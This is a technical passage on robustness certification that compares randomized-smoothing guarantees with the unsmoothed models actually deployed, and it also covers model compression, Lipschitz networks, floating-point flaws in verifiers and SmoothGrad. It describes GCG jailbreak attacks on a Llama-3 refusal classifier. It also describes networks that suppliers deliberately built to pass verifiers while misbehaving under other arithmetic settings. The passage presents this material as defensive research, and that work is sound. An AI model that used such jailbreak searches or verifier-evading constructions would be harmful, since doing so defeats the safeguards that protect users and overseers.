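Suppose that f returns "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph x. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. Now suppose that f is changed to return "dog" at every input within 0.5 of x and is otherwise unchanged. The vote share moves by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, which is too little to detect with any practical number of noisy copies. The certificate still gives a radius of 0.58, and it is still correct, because the vote returns "cat" at every input within that radius. But the altered f, run without noise, returns "dog"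 on x and on every input within 0.5 of it.

The altered region can be much larger. If f returned "dog" everywhere within a distance of 13 from x, fewer than one vote in a million would change. That distance is enough to move every colour value in the photograph by 59 brightness steps.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a ball of wrong answers centred on a test image, although a dishonest supplier could put one there. Even so, the example rules out any general theorem that derives a guarantee about f from the vote share. Such a theorem would need assumptions about f, and randomized smoothing is appealing because it makes none.

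Cohen and colleagues train the network f on noisy images because natural and noisy images hardly overlap at moderately high noise levels. If f were trained only on natural images, its training data would include nothing like the noisy inputs it classifies in the vote. Lin and colleagues report that certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate of the required size) drops sharply when f is trained only on clean data.

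A failed certificate is not evidence that the unsmoothed model f is fragile. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports that a classifier that reads text together with an image had 100% accuracy without noise, but 3.8% when smoothing replaced words throughout the text at a corruption rate of 0.5. When only the tokens appended after the prompt could be replaced, accuracy at the same rate was 88.8%. Heavy replacement destroys the meaning of the text, so the smoothed model's low accuracy is weak evidence of how f handles an intact prompt with one word changed.

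Less noise would bring the vote closer to f, but it would also shrink the certified radius. With σ = 0.01 and 100,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.038. A radius of 0.5 would be 50σ, and certifying it would take more than 10⁵⁰⁰ unanimous votes.

### Why a Lipschitz bound is no rescue

If f has Lipschitz constant L, a margin above 2Lσ√d guarantees that f and its smoothed version predict the same class. An operator might try to certify the smoothed model and then use this condition to extend the certificate to f.

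But a margin that large already certifies f directly, so anyone who can prove that f meets the condition doesn't need the vote. A shift of length r lowers the top score by at most Lr and raises the runner-up by at most Lr, so f keeps its answer until r reaches the margin divided by 2L. If the margin is above 2Lσ√d, that distance is more than σ√d. At σ = 0.25, σ√d is about 13.9 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 97 for an ImageNet image, whereas 100,000 unanimous votes certify a distance of only 0.95 for either.

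### Flat boundaries

There is one case in which the certificate applies to f exactly. Suppose f has two classes separated by a flat boundary, and x lies at distance D from it. The only part of the noise that matters is the part at right angles to the boundary, which is a single draw from a bell curve of size σ. The noisy copy stays on the same side with probability p_A = Φ(D/σ), so

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = D

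for every σ. The certified radius is f's own distance to the boundary, and Cohen and colleagues prove that a shift just beyond it changes the answer.

Any vote share therefore corresponds to a distance from x to a hypothetical flat boundary that would produce the same votes. The certificate is informative about an actual f to the extent that f's nearest boundary is about that far from x. In the altered-ball example, the hypothetical boundary is 0.58 from x, but f already misclassifies x.

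Some researchers expected real networks to be close to the flat case. Cohen and colleagues cite several earlier works that proposed robustness to Gaussian noise as a proxy for robustness to adversarial changes. One was "Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" (Ford et al., 2019).

For every classifier, errors in noise guarantee adversarial examples close to noisy images. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard theorem of probability. If f is wrong on a share q of noisy copies, with q below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(q) of an error. For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.25 puts half of the copies within 0.58 of a mistake, although they are about 13.9 from the original photograph. But a low error rate in noise does not guarantee that mistakes are far from the clean image.

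Cohen and colleagues describe the earlier works as making a hypothesis about how one network, f, behaves under two kinds of change, whereas randomized smoothing uses f's behaviour in noise to build a new classifier, g. Smoothing replaces the hypothesis about f with a theorem about g, and unlike the hypothesis, the theorem does not depend on the shape of the decision boundary.

Two older results on handwritten digits fit a flat boundary better than they may seem to. In the first, Szegedy and colleagues found that small chosen changes fooled their networks on every image, while larger random noise almost never did. Their images have 784 pixels, so a change with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel has a total length of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6. Noise with σ = 0.1 would cross a flat boundary at that distance only if it moved the image 16 standard deviations toward the boundary, which in practice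 never happens. A flat boundary would therefore also produce a near-zero error rate in noise, so the result does not prove that the errors lie in isolated pockets.

The second is that noise training failed in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues. Their attack moved every pixel by the same amount, and one version of the noise training also moved every pixel by that amount, randomly up or down. The attack's total length was 28 times the noise scale σ, all of it in a harmful direction. Training on noise pushes a flat boundary only a few σ away, because the noise almost never reaches further. Noise training should therefore protect f against changes of up to a few σ and do little against larger ones.

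### Attacks with and without the vote

If that is right, a network trained on noise should resist attacks that change the image only slightly, even when it runs without a vote. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet. For ImageNet they used networks trained by Cohen and colleagues. They attacked each noise-trained network twice, once as the base of a vote over 10,000 noisy copies and once on its own. Both attacks took 20 steps along the gradient and limited the length of the change, with limits from 0.25 to 2 for colour images and from 1.5 to 5 for digits.

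Gao and colleagues found that the networks without a vote were about as robust as the smoothed ones, especially at low noise levels. In two of their charts, the two versions' accuracy curves almost overlap at either low or high noise. Smoothing a network that had not been trained on noise made its accuracy collapse at lower noise levels. Most of the measured robustness seems to have come from training on noise, and the vote added the certificate.

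This comparison has two weaknesses. It used an attack designed for smoothed models on the vote, but a standard attack on the network alone. Also, a failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example in 20 steps. The results are reasonable evidence of how often f withstands ordinary attacks, but they are not evidence for a worst-case claim.

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that noise training does not benefit the smoothed classifier in general without stronger assumptions about the data, and they describe distributions for which it does help. Gao and colleagues measured the overlap on particular networks and image datasets, so it may not hold for others.

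Another experiment suggests that different changes fool f and g. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) compares training on adversarial examples from attacks on the smoothed classifier g with training on examples from attacks on the base classifier f, with or without added noise. Training on the examples from attacks on g gave higher certified accuracy overall, which would be surprising if the same changes fooled both models.

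#### Language models that classify network traffic

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) extends these tests to language models. Li fine-tuned two open 8-billion-parameter models to recognise network attacks from a written description of the traffic. Li added noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes, so the certificates cover changes only to those features.

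Training again made a large difference. The percentages below are the share of test inputs that the vote classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.05, at σ = 0.25.

| Traffic collection | Model | Trained on clean data | Trained with noisy copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 21% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 14% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 33% | 82% |
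| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 57% | 100% |

The clean-trained model was about 84% accurate on CIC-IDS-2018 without noise, so the low scores in the first two rows come from instability under noise, not a poor classifier. On a third collection, the same noisy training gave scores of only 4% and 10%. Doubling the number of noisy copies per training example raised them to 76% and 69%.

Li also attacked the models with and without a vote over 20 noisy copies. On CIC-IDS-2018, the attack changed 8.6% of the vote's correct answers at both attack strengths. This was 7.4 points lower than for the base model at the weaker setting and 10.5 points lower at the stronger one, so the base model's rates were 16.0% and 19.1%. (Li's text gives an average reduction of 7.5 points, but these two reductions average about 9.) On HIKARI-2021, the attack succeeded against the vote 1.6% of the time at the weaker setting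 and never at the stronger one, compared with 4.0% and 4.7% for the base model.

The base model therefore resisted at least 80% of the attacks in every setting, and the vote stopped many of the rest. But Li designed the attacks against a separate model made of decision trees and then transferred them to the language models. An attacker with access to the language model would probably do better against both the base model and the vote. The certificates do not depend on the choice of attack, but they apply only to the vote.

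The difference between f and g matters here because the vote takes so much computation. Li used 200 passes through the language model to certify each input and concludes that this rules out real-time use. A company could certify a test set offline and then screen live traffic with single passes. The certified accuracy in its report would then describe the smoothed model g, not the base model f that screens the traffic.

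#### A safety classifier that hides words

Gaussian noise can't be added to words directly, so some methods smooth a language model by hiding part of the prompt. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, did this for a classifier built on Llama-3 that decides whether to refuse a request. Their method makes many copies of the prompt, each with a random selection of the user's tokens, and takes a vote over the classifier's answers. If an attacker has changed only a few tokens, many copies may contain none of them, and the attack cannot have changed the answers on those copies.

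The certificate disappears as the share of tokens kept approaches 100%, because every copy then contains every changed token. Keeping every token is ordinary single-pass use, so this method proves nothing about deterministic language models. Cheng and colleagues conclude more broadly that these models have no certified robustness to changed tokens. However, a single-pass classifier that refuses every request is perfectly robust, and the method would still give it no certificate.

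An attack called GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that gets past a model's refusals. It succeeded 84.2% of the time against the original Llama-3 and 1.2% of the time against the smoothed model with 70% of the tokens kept. The original model had neither the vote nor the additional training on partly hidden prompts, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

The certificates reported by Cheng and colleagues also rely on a weaker condition than their proof requires. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The proof requires the gap between the two vote shares to be above 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem and algorithm only require it to be above 1 − 2ρ. When each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, so ρ is 0.3. The proof then requires a gap above 1.4, which is impossible because vote shares can't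 differ by more than 1. A classifier that reacts to that one token could flip the vote, so the average certified radius of 14.6 tokens reported for this setting does not follow from the proof.

### How people misread certificates

An operator who runs the vote can still expect too much of a certificate. Cullen and colleagues argue that the words "certified" and "guaranteed" suggest a secure model, and that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. The certified radius is a distance within which the predicted class stays the same, but in their view papers often present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The prediction may be wrong, and the certified input may itself be an adversarial example.

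A randomized smoothing certificate does not show whether the model's answer is right. For example, suppose a classifier ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.25, smoothing certifies every input with a radius of 0.17.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that a company that believes its model is certifiably safe may drop other protections, even though a certificate for changes up to a certain length is unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image. Attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. They argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and useful signal.

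Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed model g returns the same class for every shift of the input shorter than R, but not that this class is correct. Their certified accuracy counts an image only if the vote is both correct and certified, which they can check because test images have labels. Users' inputs have no labels, so no one can check the class this way, and a certificate may be misread as showing that the class is correct.

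Cullen and colleagues also go too far when they call the absence of a certificate the only reliable signal. Suppose an attacker may have altered an input that arrives with a certified radius of 0.64. If the alteration was shorter than 0.64, the original input lies inside the certified ball, so the vote would have returned the same class for it. A successful attack on a certified input must therefore have moved it by at least the certified radius. This helps an operator who has reason to believe that attackers are limited to short changes, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant under that assumption.

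This reasoning depends on running the vote. Cohen and colleagues report that their smoothed ImageNet classifier was correct on 49% of test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The certificates set no upper or lower limit on the share of images that the same network, run without noise, would classify correctly throughout that radius.

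## Carrying a certificate over to the model that runs

A certificate for a smoothed model protects users only if the operator deploys that model. An operator who runs a different model can switch to the smoothed model, train a faster network to imitate it, measure how often the deployed network disagrees with one that already has a certificate, accept a guarantee that holds on average, or prove a property of the deployed network directly. These options differ in the resources they require and in which function the guarantee covers.

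### Running the vote around an existing classifier

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on noisy images, so a vote over its answers rarely gives a useful certificate. Salman developed denoised smoothing for classifiers that an operator can't or won't retrain. It puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of the classifier to remove the noise. Each noisy copy of an image passes through both networks, and the most common answer becomes the output. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, including the denoiser and classifier combined. A poor denoiser lowers the top answer's share of the vote and shrinks the certified radius, but the certificate is still correct.

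Salman trained denoisers to minimise the squared difference between their output and the original image. Salman also used an objective that penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the cleaned-up image differently from the original. That objective needs gradients from inside the classifier, which a customer of a commercial image service can't get, so Salman trained the denoiser against surrogate classifiers and then attached it to the one that needed protection. A bad match between the surrogates and the service reduces the certified radius but doesn't make any certificate false, because the votes still come from the service itself.

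Smoothing a standard ImageNet classifier gave a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5. Adding a denoiser trained through that classifier raised the accuracy to 33%, while a denoiser trained on surrogate classifiers gave 31%. In the same comparison, a classifier trained on noisy images from the start reached 52%.

Salman states explicitly that the guarantee covers the new combination, not the old classifier, so an application that calls the old service directly gets no protection. A customer who wraps the service must call it 100 times to classify one image with 100 votes.

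### Why an imitation does not inherit the certificate

Campbell and colleagues tried to get rid of the vote by training a network h to output the Gaussian average in a single pass. They started from an ordinary network f and retrained it for one pass through the ImageNet training set, without labels. In outline, the training minimised

½‖h(x) − f(x)‖² + (σ²/2)‖∇h(x)‖²

The squared difference keeps h close to f, and the gradient term penalises steep slopes. Under idealised conditions, the function that minimises the sum of the two terms is approximately f_σ, the average of f over Gaussian noise. h took 0.011 seconds per image on a graphics card, while a vote took 0.093 seconds.

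The exact average, f_σ, has a provable radius. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, no change to the input shorter than 1.25σ times the margin can alter the top class of f_σ. At σ = 0.25 and a margin of 0.6, the radius is 0.19.

The network h only approximates f_σ, so the certificate carries over to h only if someone can bound the approximation error. Suppose every score of h is within η of the matching score of f_σ, at x and at every input the attacker can reach. Switching from h to f_σ at the original input can reduce the margin by up to 2η, and switching back to h at the altered input can reduce it by up to another 2η. The radius for h is therefore 1.25σ(m − 4η), where m is the margin of h at x. In the example, an error of 0.05 cuts the radius from 0.19 to 0.13, and an error of 0.15 reduces it to zero.

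Training does not provide such an η, because it lowers the average error on training images, while an attacker looks for inputs where the approximation is worst. The derivation by Campbell and colleagues also assumes that images are spread roughly evenly over the input space, which is implausible for photographs.

They took the predicted class from one pass through h but computed the reported radius in the usual way, by running h on noisy copies of the image. That radius applies to a vote over h's predictions on noisy copies and does not guarantee the prediction from a single pass, which is what h was trained for.

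Attacks give some evidence about the single pass. Campbell and colleagues measured how far an attack had to move an image to push the correct class out of the network's top five. With a standard gradient attack, the median distance was 2.76 for h and 1.03 for the original network. With DDN, an attack that finds smaller changes, it was 1.07 for h and 0.86 for the original. The imitation probably made the network more robust, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the attack.

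A shortcut in computing the vote share can break a certificate in the same way. Lin and colleagues approximate the effect of noise on the network's scores with a straight line instead of running the network on noisy copies. They then fit a probability distribution to the result and draw 100,000 samples from it. Their confidence bound accounts for random sampling error but not for the error of the fit. A straight line is a good approximation for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise added to an ImageNet image has a length of about 194.

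The ImageNet results suggest that the fit has a large error. The method certified correct answers on 67.0% of images at radius zero for a network trained without noise. Counting real votes for a classifier trained without noise gave 0.4%. The fitted distribution therefore seems to describe a function other than the vote. An operator who deployed the vote because of these certificates would find it wrong or undecided on almost every image.

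### Bounding the disagreement under noise

Operators often certify a full-precision network and then deploy a compressed copy to save memory. Repeating the certification for every copy can take days of computing. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that part of the original certificate carries over to the copy.

Let f be the original network, f′ the compressed copy, and ζ an upper limit on the probability that they give different labels to a noisy copy of x. The compressed copy can fail to return class A only if the original fails to return it or the two disagree. So if f returns A with probability at least p_A, then f′ returns it with probability at least p_A − ζ. As long as this is above one half, the vote over f′ returns A at every input closer to x than

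R′ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ)

Nobody has to check agreement anywhere except around x, because the smoothing theorem extends a vote share at x to the whole ball.

To estimate ζ, Ugare and colleagues run f′ on some of the noisy copies already used for f and count the mismatches. At σ = 1 with 8-bit compression, the upper confidence limit on ζ, computed from 1,000 noisy copies per image, averaged 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. Even if the networks agree on all 1,000 copies, the limit is about 0.005 at 99% confidence, so they may disagree much less often than these limits.

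The table gives the radius before and after compression for σ = 1 and ζ = 0.009.

| Vote share of the original | Radius for the vote over f | Radius for the vote over f′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.07 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 2.33 |

The loss is small for ordinary vote shares and large for nearly unanimous ones, where Φ⁻¹ is steep. Ugare and colleagues therefore count new votes from f′ whenever the original model's vote share is above a threshold, set at 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet.

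The method saves time because a proportion near zero takes fewer samples to estimate precisely than one near a half. Estimating a proportion to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true value is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. For 500 images, certifying the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, and certifying the ImageNet network to a comparable average radius took 22.5 hours instead of 27.8. The error probabilities add up, so two estimates that each fail at most 0.1% of the time give a certificate that fails at most 0.2% of the time.

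Larger changes to the network reduce the radius that can be certified. Deleting the 20% of weights closest to zero in the ImageNet network raised ζ to 0.08. With that ζ, a vote share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.92 instead of 1.28. The method was also slower than certifying the changed network from scratch.

This theorem links two smoothed models. It can't link a smoothed model to an unsmoothed one, because ζ counts disagreements on noisy copies, while a single pass uses the unaltered image. Ugare and colleagues' accuracy figures for 500 ImageNet images and a network trained with noise of σ = 1 show how much difference that can make.

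| | With the vote | Single pass, no noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 48.8% | 9.6% |
| 8-bit copy | 48.6% | 9.6% |

Compression barely changed the accuracy, but removing the vote changed the answer on at least 39% of the images. The similar robustness that Gao and colleagues measured with and without a vote therefore doesn't extend to this network. An operator who certified the full-precision vote and then served single passes through the 8-bit copy would have both compressed the model and removed the vote, and this method accounts only for the compression.

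### Accepting a guarantee on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a quick test, which they call a proxy certificate, to use on the smoothed model in place of a full certificate. It adds noise to the input once, runs the network once, and accepts the predicted class if the network's score for it is above a threshold λ, which is hard to choose.

To calibrate the test, the operator collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the same source as users' inputs and computes the full certificate for each. If an input has a full certificate, no attacker within the radius can flip the vote, so approval is safe. A false approval, in which the test approves an answer that an attacker has flipped, can therefore happen only on inputs without a full certificate. The operator picks the lowest λ at which the test approves those inputs rarely enough.

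"Rarely enough" has to mean less than the 5% target, because an attacker can also alter an input to make approval more likely. The approval test runs on a noisy copy, so the smoothing bound limits how much the attacker can gain. For the rate to stay below 5% after a shift of length r, it must be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

before the shift. The table gives this limit for σ = 0.5, together with the share of ImageNet images that each method certified with a ResNet-50 classifier.

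| Radius | Approval rate allowed in calibration | Full certificate | Quick test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 78.79% | 72.88% |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.06% | 56.11% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.91% | 46.29% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 54.65% | 29.01% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.54% | none |

The entry is missing because the calibration set is too small. The method adds one imaginary false approval as a safety allowance, so with 500 inputs the estimated rate cannot fall below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. Meeting a limit of 0.08% would take about 1,200 inputs. A variant that runs 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image avoids this problem. With a larger network, a vision transformer, the variant certified 38.9% of images at radius 0.75, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

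At radius 0.14, the quick test needs one pass per image, and the full certificate needs 1,950. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the operator can't run f just once. An operator who doesn't want to lose certified images can run the full certificate whenever the quick test refuses. That combination approved 72.35% of images with an average of 779 certification passes. It approved 2.29 percentage points more than the full certificate alone, and these extra images are the quick test's false approvals, which the full certificate would have rejected.

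The guarantee allows the attacker to choose the most damaging change within the radius for each input, but its 5% limit applies to the average over inputs. A million inputs could therefore include 50,000 false approvals, possibly concentrated in one group of users. The limit also applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a single set can exceed 5%. With the vision transformer at radius zero, the measured rate was 5.79%.

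The original inputs must also resemble the calibration set, so the guarantee covers an attacker who alters somebody else's photograph but not one who chooses an unusual photograph to alter.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation. It drops the vote and takes both the label and the approval from one noisy pass. Calibration compares f's outputs on a clean input and a noisy copy of it and counts the approved disagreements, so it needs no full certificate. The guarantee is that, on average over inputs, the test approves a label different from f's answer on the unaltered input at most 5% of the time, even after an attack. Unlike the other smoothing methods here, this one gives a guarantee about the unsmoothed network's answer. But the operator still has to add noise before running f, and the guarantee gives no certainty about any particular input.

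### Building a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1

For a guarantee about a single noiseless pass, an operator can use a network whose Lipschitz constant is small by design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents image classifiers in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Most of the layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Others shift features to neighbouring positions in the image or take the absolute value of some of them. The product of the layers' constants, which bounds the constant of the whole network, is therefore also at most 1. In ordinary networks this product is far too large to be useful.

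Computing the certificate then takes one pass through the network and no sampling. If a two-class network outputs a single number whose sign gives the class, an output of 0.3 can't change sign until the input has moved by 0.3. With more classes, Hu and colleagues treat each rival class as a separate two-class problem and use the smallest of the resulting radii.

Their largest networks have 2 billion parameters. One of them correctly classified 57.0% of ImageNet images and certified 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. Another, trained to withstand larger changes, classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4% at a radius of 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues reported 56.08% certified accuracy at 0.14 for the full smoothing certificate and 48.53% for their quick test, so the deterministic guarantee still comes with lower certified accuracy. Wider networks may narrow the gap. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet,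 increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

The bigger drawback is that this method doesn't certify an existing network, so the operator must train a new one under the constraint and deploy it. Hu and colleagues also left out attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound, so their design doesn't transfer directly to current language models.

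### Proofs that cover two networks

Suppose a company has verified one network over a region of inputs and wants to deploy a slightly different one. Equivalence verification proves a limit on how much the two networks' scores can differ on the same input. The proof about the first network carries over if that network's margin stays above twice the limit throughout the region.

Bounding the difference between two models directly can give a tighter result than bounding each model separately. Suppose f(x) = x has a compressed copy f′(x) = 0.99x, with x between 0 and 1. Separate bounds put f between 0 and 1 and f′ between 0 and 0.99, which allows a difference of up to 1. A verifier that tracks the shared input computes the difference as 0.01x, which can't exceed 0.01. Compressed networks are good candidates for this method because their weights are close to the originals.

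Abstraction takes a different route and simplifies the network so that the error can only go in one direction. Suppose a network computes a risk score from two inputs a and b between 0 and 1:

f(a, b) = ReLU(0.9a + 0.2b) + ReLU(0.8a + 0.3b)

Replacing both units by copies of one unit with the larger of each pair of weights gives

g(a, b) = 2·ReLU(0.9a + 0.3b)

Neither input is negative, so g is at least as large as f everywhere. The maximum of g is 2.4. A proof that g stays below 2.5 therefore also proves that f does, even though the two functions differ at almost every input.

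A failure of g does not imply a failure of f. With a limit of 2.3, g exceeds the limit at a = b = 1, but f is only 2.2 there. The verifier has to check such a counterexample on f and, if f is within the limit, undo some of the simplification and try again.

An abstraction satisfies the inequality by construction, but a network trained only to imitate another, like the stand-in for the database index in the verification competition, is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

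Both kinds of proof give worst-case guarantees for f itself, with no noise and no error probability. Ugare and colleagues cite several methods that reuse deterministic proofs across similar networks, but report that these can't scale to ImageNet.

### Real numbers and running programs

The Lipschitz bounds and formal proofs above treat a network as a function on real numbers. The deployed model stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after every operation. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained their networks in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. An orthogonal matrix stored with rounding errors is only approximately orthogonal. If rounding let each of 32 layers stretch distances by 0.4%, the Lipschitz constant would be 1.14, and the true radii would be 12% smaller than those calculated with a constant of 1.

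Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this makes the deployed network a different mathematical object from the one that verifiers study. Their simplest example is the sum

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

A double-precision number has 53 binary digits of precision. Just above 2⁵³, the whole numbers the computer can store are two apart, so it can't store 2⁵³ + 1 and may round it down to 2⁵³. If it does, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but adding the same numbers in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

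More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem, because even a verifier with perfect precision would correctly compute the sum as 1, and the deployed program could still output 0. A neural network computes many long sums, and the order in which it adds the terms depends on the software library, the processor and how many inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from run to run.

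Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. In the left-to-right order, the sum 2⁵³ + 1 becomes an interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves an interval from 0 to 2, which contains both possible outputs. In the other order every step is exact, so the interval contains only 1 and excludes the other possible output, 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval always contains the real-number answer, and that it contains the deployed answer if the verifier uses the deployed order of operations. If that order is unknown, the deployed answer may fall outside the interval. They also prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce the lowest possible output, and they suspect that finding an order that does is NP-hard.

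#### Which verifiers failed

A dishonest supplier can exploit this gap by building a network that behaves well under one kind of arithmetic and badly under another. Szász and colleagues built five such networks from a classifier of handwritten digits. Their accuracy was 98.11% in the benign settings and 0.11% in the others. One network switched between the two depending on whether the same graphics card processed one image at a time or ten.

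They then ran well-known verifiers on the first 100 test images. A verifier caught the problem if it certified none of them. One kind of network reacted to the number format, and three others, increasingly difficult for the verifier, reacted to the order of addition.

| Verifier | Number format | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
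| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the harder network to luck, since the verifiers that caught its bad behaviour may have used wider intervals or happened to add numbers in an order that exposed it. Verifiers failed on the hardest network, though its bad behaviour did not appear in any of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size that the team tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, since nobody can easily list every order of addition that a complex system might use.

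Networks that nobody has tampered with can also violate a verifier's guarantee, though by much less. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained ordinary robust classifiers and darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just prove them safe. They then searched the supposedly safe region around each image for one that the running program misclassified. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered two image collections and five ways of computing the same network. Small colour photographs accounted for 66 of the 82.

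Jia and Rinard chose these images because they lay at the edge of what the verifier could prove. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the correct class's lead over the next class at the starting point was below about 0.0000008, and the largest lead it overcame was 0.0003. CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images safe and none of the darkened ones, so it did not wrongly certify any of them. Rounding is therefore mainly a danger to certificates with almost no margin, provided the network was trained honestly. An untrusted supplier can make the effect of rounding as large as they like, so a margin in the real-number calculation does not protect against it.

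#### Proposed repairs

Jia and Rinard argue that adding a safety margin by verifying a slightly larger region than necessary is not a general solution, because the error has no fixed size. They also consider exact solvers, but the resulting proofs would apply only to a program that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that supported this.

A more practical approach is for the verifier to round every bound outwards and account for the deployed program's errors. Jia and Rinard cite DeepZ and DeepPoly as tools that already maintain such bounds, and they recommend that verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover. Szász and colleagues later showed why that statement is necessary, finding that both tools still missed the network whose behaviour depended on the number format and the one with the hardest order of addition. They offer no finished replacement,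 but they expect a sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployment, ideally a fixed order of operations, number format and rounding rule that the verifier copies exactly. The operator then has to keep those settings, since a faster convolution routine or a new processor could invalidate the proof.

Another repair changes the network so that small errors disappear. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting every weight to multiples of one step size and every unit's output to multiples of another. Each exact sum is then a multiple of the product of the two steps, which is 0.0001 if both steps are 0.01. As long as the program's error is below 0.00005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer, whatever the order of addition. The verifier and the program then compute the same function. But the operator must train and deploy a coarser network, and in 2020 Jia and Rinard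 considered robust training for such networks under-explored.

Smoothing avoids part of this problem because the votes can come from the deployed program, rounding included. If certification and deployment use different hardware, the two set-ups can be treated as two networks and the ζ between them measured with the method of Ugare and colleagues. A network that is right 98% of the time on one machine and almost never on the other would probably have a very large ζ, and the certificate would be lost. This works only if the test runs in the real deployment environment. A small theoretical gap remains, because the smoothing theorem assumes noise from a continuous bell curve, but a computer adds rounded noise to a rounded image.

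## Explanations computed on a smoothed version or a local linear fit

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to a model's answer. The simplest attribution is the gradient of the deployed model's output with respect to the input. Because that gradient is usually hard to read, the most popular tools use a surrogate instead. They compute either the gradient of a smoothed model or the slopes of a linear function fitted to the model's answers near the input.

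### Why gradient maps look like static

A gradient map colours each pixel by how steeply the class score changes with that pixel. *SmoothGrad* shows such a map for a photograph of a gazelle. The bright pixels match the animal only roughly, and many seem randomly placed.

The map may highlight scattered pixels because the network really depends on them, in which case the map is accurate, or because the network's slopes fluctuate so quickly that the slope at this exact image means little. To test the second explanation, *SmoothGrad* follows one pixel's slopes along a straight line from a photograph to a copy with noise of size 0.01, which looks identical to a person. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the slopes for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a lot, even compared with the steepest slope in the whole image. The slopes do fluctuate, but this doesn't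 prove that the fluctuations are irrelevant to how the network classifies images.

A gradient can also miss important features. If a network already assigns "gazelle" a probability near 1, small changes to the horns may barely affect that probability, even though removing the horns would change the answer.

Without further assumptions, the gradient at one input gives no information about the model's answers at other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for polynomials of any degree. For any value and gradient at x, and any yes-or-no labels on a finite list of other inputs, some polynomial matches them all. The gradient becomes informative if the model's slopes are bounded and change slowly, but there is no useful guarantee that ordinary networks meet these conditions.

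### SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the smoothed model

The SmoothGrad method makes noisy copies of an image, computes the gradient at each copy and averages the results. *SmoothGrad* recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little visible change in the average beyond 50 copies.

The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + σz)]

As the number of copies grows, the method therefore converges to the gradient of f_σ, the Gaussian-smoothed score. The kinks in a ReLU network don't change this result, because a noisy copy almost never lands exactly on one.

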